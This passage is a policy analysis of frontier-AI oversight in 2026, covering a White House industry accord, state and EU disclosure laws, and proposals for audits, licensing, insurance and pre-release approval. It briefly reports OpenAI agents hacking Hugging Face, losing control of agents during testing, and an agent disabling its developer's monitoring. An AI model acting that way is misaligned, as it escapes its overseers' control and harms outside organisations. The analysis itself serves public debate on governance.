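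Trump also defended self-policing by saying that the models are "very complex" and that it is very hard for somebody to come in from outside. This is a version of the argument that engineers understand their own process best. But if outsiders cannot understand the models, the accord's third layer is worthless, and so is the government's early access. The nuclear industry dealt with this problem by borrowing engineers from other utilities for its inspections. AI companies would find that difficult, because an engineer on loan from a competitor could learn valuable secrets.

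### The promised overseer

At the signing, Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord. Rugaber and colleagues report that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise."

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes Clayton as its leader and names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar." The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on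 AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The Force is about the size Trump had suggested for his committee, and Ferguson's membership adds the agency Trump had left off his list. But its announced job is to coordinate federal policy, keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Checking whether six companies have appointed competent auditors would be a different kind of work, and cabinet members have little time for it.

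Promoting an industry can also conflict with regulating it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency had done both for nuclear power, and gave the job of regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The companies could fill in some of the missing detail themselves, since they agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. The founders of the gene synthesis consortium wrote a demanding protocol this way, encouraged by large customers and a forthcoming government standard. The AI companies have not set a deadline. The most conspicuous act of restraint by a signatory since September was Anthropic's postponement of pretraining for its next model. Anthropic decided on this alone, and it is not one of the four steps.

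### A start or a settlement

The people who signed and promoted the accord disagree about what comes next. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." Zuckerberg also called it a start. Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interpreted this statement as declaring the job done.

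Think tanks were also divided over self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had taken the opposite side at the Brookings Institution shortly before the signing. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wanted to make sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

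Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, and that innovation can also make models safer. That is a fair defence of flexible rules, but the accord contains no new regulatory requirements to balance against innovation. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, told the news agency that he doubted self-policing deserved so much faith. He cited the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve.

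Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went furthest, calling for "robust legal liability," regulation, and an end to the race that leads developers to make unsafe decisions at the public's expense. His objection would apply even if every signatory kept its word. Like the six firms in the earlier example, the companies have reason to spend only enough on safety to protect themselves from their own losses, and honest auditors would hold them only to that level.

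Courts may make companies pay for more of the damage they cause. A class action over the Hugging Face incident alleges that OpenAI broke a California law against computer fraud. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims," according to Duball. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to want a strict auditor. But damages work best when a company can afford to pay them, and neither firm could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

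### What a promise not to restrict AI does to the threat

Hours before the signing, Trump gave up much of his bargaining power by promising that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails." He said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. His vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked Congress for one law, which would make the name "super intelligence" official.

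The AI companies made their promise to a president who had just said that he would not regulate them. By contrast, when the wireless industry promised to improve, the Federal Communications Commission kept its proposed rule on surprise phone bills in reserve.

Under Fleckinger and Glachant's formula, a developer will spend less on a voluntary programme when a law becomes less likely. Suppose a federal safety law would cost a developer $200 million, and the developer now spends nothing on outside audits. If it sees a 30% chance that the law will pass, it will pay up to $60 million for a programme that prevents it. If the president's opposition reduces the chance to 5%, it will pay no more than $10 million. That might pay for an audit that satisfies the wording of the accord, but probably not for one in which the auditor spends months inside the company.

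Congress is unlikely to restore the threat soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive." Rapid progress is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to avoid a law that requires independent audits and leaves the details to an agency.

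The accord may make a law less likely. Voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter rules in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, and six well-known companies signing together at the White House could have the same effect, though the accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The promises can have value even if the threat is weak. In Short and Toffel's study, facilities that volunteered without an explicit threat were more likely to keep their promises. But close monitoring by regulators also mattered, and the accord does not provide for it.

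The threat of regulation has not disappeared either. Trump's opposition binds nobody after January 2029, which is soon for companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. His administration also restricted AI in June, three months before he promised not to. A developer might reasonably conclude that the government will leave it alone until a model alarms officials, and then act without warning. That prospect encourages companies to avoid visible incidents, but gives them much less reason to check controls that have not yet failed.

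Local communities also have some power. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said the executives had agreed to calm the bipartisan opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. He suggested that if the opposition continued, data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations." A town that controls a site an AI company needs could ask for something in return, as Cambridge did of Biogen. It could get money or cheaper electricity, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether a model in the data centre was safe. State legislatures are better placed to judge that, and they have been acting where Congress has not.

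## State and European disclosure laws for frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that turn an AI company's safety promises into legal duties. The company still writes its own safety framework, but it must publish and follow it, and the state can seek a fine if it does not.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach."

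The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The developer must describe its approach to each, but the law sets no minimum level of caution. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

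SB 53 requires more than disclosure. The law firm Davis Polk points out that developers must also carry out the practices they describe. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, or making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith.

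Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The requirement covers some of the internal use that the federal testing framework does not.

### What each law requires

The laws measure a model's size by the number of calculations used to train it. The table gives the New York law as amended in March 2026, and the European column includes some details from a voluntary code that supplements the AI Act.

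| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same | A summary of training data; under the code, safety summaries where needed |
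| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | No special provision; general employment law applies | Protection and confidential channels | General EU whistleblower law |
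| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year | The code calls for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
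| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement powers due in August 2026 |

New York's law became similar to California's only after the governor insisted on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

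The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let a court judge a developer's conduct by a public standard instead of the developer's own. In exchange, a company can use much the same framework in both states. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and will have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

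Illinois added the annual audit in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The 72-hour deadline comes from the bill that legislators passed in May, as described in *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

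A developer that hires its own auditor can presumably replace one it finds too strict, as factories in Gujarat once could. The audit also checks compliance with a law that mainly requires the developer to keep its own promises.

California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, though SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from assessing whether a company's controls comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would set separate standards while national and international ones were still developing.

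### Who may speak up

Because California has no audits or routine inspections, it depends heavily on employees to report problems. But SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

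An engineer outside the safety team who sees colleagues ignore a warning would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, so it would help if the company had broken its published framework, but it might not if the framework allowed the dangerous conduct. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, visiting engineers rather than the plant's own safety staff warned that operators were sleeping.

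SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it does cover. Large developers must let them report concerns anonymously and must give them monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### The European Union's duties and its code

The AI Act gives European officials more say over whether a company's precautions are good enough. Under the Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it is advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The EU presumes this at a tenth of California's computing power threshold, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The Act has no revenue test, so it also covers small companies with powerful models.

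The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. A company that follows an easy plan of its own may still break the law, because the Act requires it to actually reduce the risks.

The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants commented, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. A company that follows the code writes a safety framework and, before putting a model on the European market, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office and publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks,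 so the EU relies more on its regulator and less on outside readers than California does.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties. A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its precautions are adequate and can expect more questions from officials. This form of co-regulation differs from Responsible Care, whose rules didn't apply to chemical firms that never joined.

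The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing these duties. The Commission could then demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change was to postpone rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or their enforcement. It would also have given the AI Office sole supervision of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, instead of sharing that work with national authorities.

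### A complaint about missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess every new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would put the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards. But the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not mention any tiers.

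OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Astra got the highest cyber rating, "critical." But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Even if OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 would require it to summarise the results of assessments under the published framework when it released each model.

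The complaint is good evidence that publication helps outsiders catch a company breaking its promises. The Midas Project only had to compare OpenAI's promises with its later documents. But a missing section is unusually easy to spot. If OpenAI had assigned every model to the lowest tier after a careless test, readers would have struggled much more to show that anything was wrong.

The possible fine is small. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. In the earlier six-firm example, a company gained $8 million by skipping a precaution, so a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every offender. A large developer may worry more about bad publicity or being found to have broken the law than about the fine.

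### An incident outside the law

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face in July. Politico reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

This could happen because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident." Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

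These thresholds spare companies from reporting every minor fault, but they also exclude many near misses that an industry could learn from. The Illinois and New York laws closely follow California's definitions, so their shorter deadlines would probably not have produced a report.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but apparently not one in which an agent only disabled the developer's own monitoring. OpenAI already needed such monitoring after the hack, so it would gain if its competitors had to pay for it too, though the public would also benefit.

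### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack in August. At the end of September, his office announced that it had subpoenaed documents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents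 more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

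Older laws can pose a greater threat to AI companies than the new disclosure law. Penalties for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message as a separate violation. At that rate, 100,000 messages could in principle lead to $250 million in penalties. A judge can also order changes that go beyond what OpenAI promised in its framework.

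The investigation also shows how little California can find out about a developer that resists. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with redacted copies of a few dozen external communications and with material it had already published. The state had neither an inspector inside the company, like those the nuclear industry had at its plants, nor samples of its own, like those Gujarat's regulator had.

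### Washington has not displaced the states

Congress has not passed a law overriding the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court or to attach conditions to federal money, but it cannot repeal those laws. New York completed its amendments and Illinois passed its law after Trump signed the order.

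Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer could hardly afford to avoid all three states, and it would gain little by publishing a framework only for their residents, since anyone can read what is posted online.

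SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter as AI companies sell more to the government, because officials might use a contract to set aside part of the law without going through Congress. California can also let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York's law has a similar option.

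California and Illinois have meanwhile limited local regulation of AI. California overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves AI regulation for the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This spares companies from having to follow dozens of local codes, but it also prevents towns from making the kind of bargain that Cambridge made with Biogen.

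### Easy promises

The main weakness of the state laws is that a company can write an undemanding framework and comply with it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The laws may also discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that promises ten safety tests and completes nine can be fined for breaking its framework, while one that promises two and completes both cannot.

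A company can also lower its standards later. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, but nobody has to approve the change. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The law therefore bars a company from quietly ignoring a promise in its framework but lets it withdraw the promise openly.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

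The best reply is that governments do not yet know what to require. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policies. Companies design the precautions, and public bodies check their claims. The report admits that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

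Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. A customer or prospective employee can see that one developer has a weaker framework than another, and a legislator can copy the stronger one into law. But comparing frameworks takes considerable expertise. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed about what a company had shown even when using simple yes-or-no indicators, and frameworks that use different categories and thresholds are harder to compare. Companies can also redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, though they must explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years.

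Much of the other information that California collects will reach the public only in summary. The state's first annual report on incidents, due on 1 January 2027, will combine the reports without naming companies, so outsiders will be able to learn whether incidents are becoming more common but not which developer to avoid.

Disclosure is therefore better at exposing broken or abandoned promises than at making companies promise enough. Newsom may be moving towards firmer requirements. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). If those regulations set a minimum standard for frontier developers, a company could no longer satisfy the state just by keeping an easy promise.

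## Proposals for stronger oversight of frontier AI

The state laws leave it mostly to the developer to decide how careful to be. Other proposals would let somebody else make that decision or overrule it. They fall into four broad types:

| | Industry-funded body | Licensed private regulators | Compulsory insurance | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The body, under government supervision | The government sets the required results, and private regulators choose the methods | Insurers, as conditions of cover | A government agency |
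| Who checks | The body's staff | The regulator that the developer hires | The insurer | The agency, or testers it licenses |
| Who can stop a release | The body or the government, depending on the design | The private regulator, under powers from the government | The insurer, by refusing cover | The agency |
| Who pays | Member companies | Developers, through fees | Developers, through premiums | Taxpayers or developers |

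By July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head three leading developers, had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

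Proposals differ on how much power the government should have. OpenAI's policy agenda would make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main testing body. But the agenda does not address whether the centre could halt a release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private non-profit body writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong, so a broker that FINRA expels generally has to close. A chemical company,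 by contrast, could leave Responsible Care and go on making chemicals.

Hassabis set out his version of a FINRA-style watchdog in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would fund the body and technical experts would staff it, under US government oversight, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that it would vet models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. It would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and invest in safety research. It would have FINRA's power only if developers could not sell their models without its approval.

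Google's own policy paper proposes less oversight, through an industry-funded, government-supervised Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify its own compliance to FARO. Pielemeier and colleagues add that established audit firms would check companies once a year, focusing at first on whether each had followed its own stated process. A company with an undemanding process could pass, as it can under the state laws.

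*Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, collects reactions to Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body. One technology strategist expected the standards to reflect the interests of member companies, which tend to dominate working groups, but still preferred imperfect standards soon to perfect ones late. Another executive thought the nuclear industry's peer inspections were a better precedent than FINRA.

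An oversight body funded by a few AI developers would depend heavily on each of them. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If five developers split the cost of a $500 million body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. The nuclear inspectors also depended on a small group of companies, but a licensing agency backed them.

FINRA's authority also has limits. It oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but its examiners did not uncover the fraud he ran through his advisory business. An AI body that examined only models due for release would similarly miss internal models, as the federal testing framework does.

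### Private regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government license private regulators and require each developer to hire one. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that showed they could achieve them. The regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods. The government would check their work and could withdraw their licences.

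A private regulator can pay for scarce experts and profit from inventing a better test, whereas a legislature would have to guess in advance which tests will work. But developers may hire the most lenient regulator, just as factories in Gujarat could hire the most lenient auditor.

The threat of losing its licence can deter a regulator from being lenient to keep a client, provided it has many clients. Suppose a regulator earns $20 million a year from each client and will lose any client it treats strictly. With 50 clients, it would risk $1 billion of revenue to keep $20 million, so a chance of more than 2% of losing its licence would deter it. With two clients, the chance would have to exceed 50%. A regulator with only one client would lose all its revenue by being strict, so no chance short of certainty would deter it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is poorly suited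 to this kind of market.

Anthropic's policy framework would assign assessors to developers at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. This would stop a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but it would also remove most of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

Their proposal also needs results that the government can measure. Officials can compare regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but not by counting the AI catastrophes each one allowed. Officials would themselves have to judge the tests, which is the work they had hoped to delegate.

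### Insurance that developers must buy

A law could instead require developers to have enough liability insurance before they release a model. With its own money at stake, the insurer could inspect the company, charge it less for taking better precautions and refuse to cover a model it considered too dangerous.

Requiring AI developers to carry insurance makes them count harm to outsiders only up to the amount that they and their insurers can pay. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Without insurance, it can lose only its assets, so a precaution that halves the risk saves it $10 million a year in expected losses. If it had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and the same precaution would cut that by $50 million. If the law required only $5 billion of cover on top of the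 developer's own assets, the precaution would save it just $12.5 million a year.

No insurer could pay for the worst AI disasters. To address this, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk it took. The company would then pay before a catastrophe that could leave no court to sue in, but the proposal works only if a smaller accident happens first.

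Insurers would also have to set premiums with little claims history. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents, while an insurer of frontier AI would depend on expert judgement and on what developers let it see. The specialised, developer-owned insurer that Trout proposes might get better access.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that regulation should add to existing liability, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued.

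### Approval before release

Amodei's plan for summer 2026 gave the government the most direct power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws while the risks were still unclear, but that the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model had shown the risks were real. He now wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

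Amodei's plan would require models above a computing-power threshold to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an option Amodei linked to regulatory markets. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. The Commerce Department had published no such limits when it made Anthropic withdraw two models that June.

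Aviation is an encouraging precedent for stronger oversight. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger of a major US airline died in an accident. But during those years the Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In the early design, MCAS could move the stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had a commercial reason to make the plane seem familiar, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

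The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, whom it authorised to act on its behalf. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that some of them had known about safety concerns but not told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of these employees said they perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA's power to ground the planes did not prevent the second crash either. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

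Unlike Google's self-certification, Amodei's plan avoids one of these problems by using testers from outside the company. Both plans would have to account for changes made after the tests, since a developer can train a model further or connect it to new tools, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS. The agency would also need enough experts of its own to notice when testers miss something.

### A wait before AI builds AI

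Amodei's later plans cover more of a company's internal work, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. In his September essay, he asked developers to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

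Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Such access can show outsiders how quickly a company's models are improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

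Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank cannot send them away. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could stop inviting them unless a law required it to let them in.

The September essay popularised the idea of "pacing" AI, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained on 18 November that nobody knew what it meant or how to carry it out. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a federal law:

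- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test and audit frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
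- The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could therefore intervene during training and internal use, whereas the earlier plan let it block only deployment. Amodei also wanted a well-defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubted that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk was immature. He still thought officials should have this power, because the alternative was to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

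The waiting period, the most original of the five, would give evaluators time to examine a model before it helped to build its successor. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait that applied to every model improvement from January 2027. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs. Lifland considered the delay helpful but too short, and preferred a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

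Under the same model, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would add only two or three days of delay, because other research continues in the meantime.

A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic's voluntary version lets staff use the new model for safety and security work, but a model that can find errors in a safety experiment can find them in any other experiment. Evaluators would need to see what researchers were asking the model to do.

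OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A number is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger, but companies would all have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. The score is also a poor measure of what a model can do once its developer has trained it to use tools.

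*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the memo does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the memo, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the principle, but it is fair to the plan because nobody could yet enforce it.

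### Why a company might ask for a law

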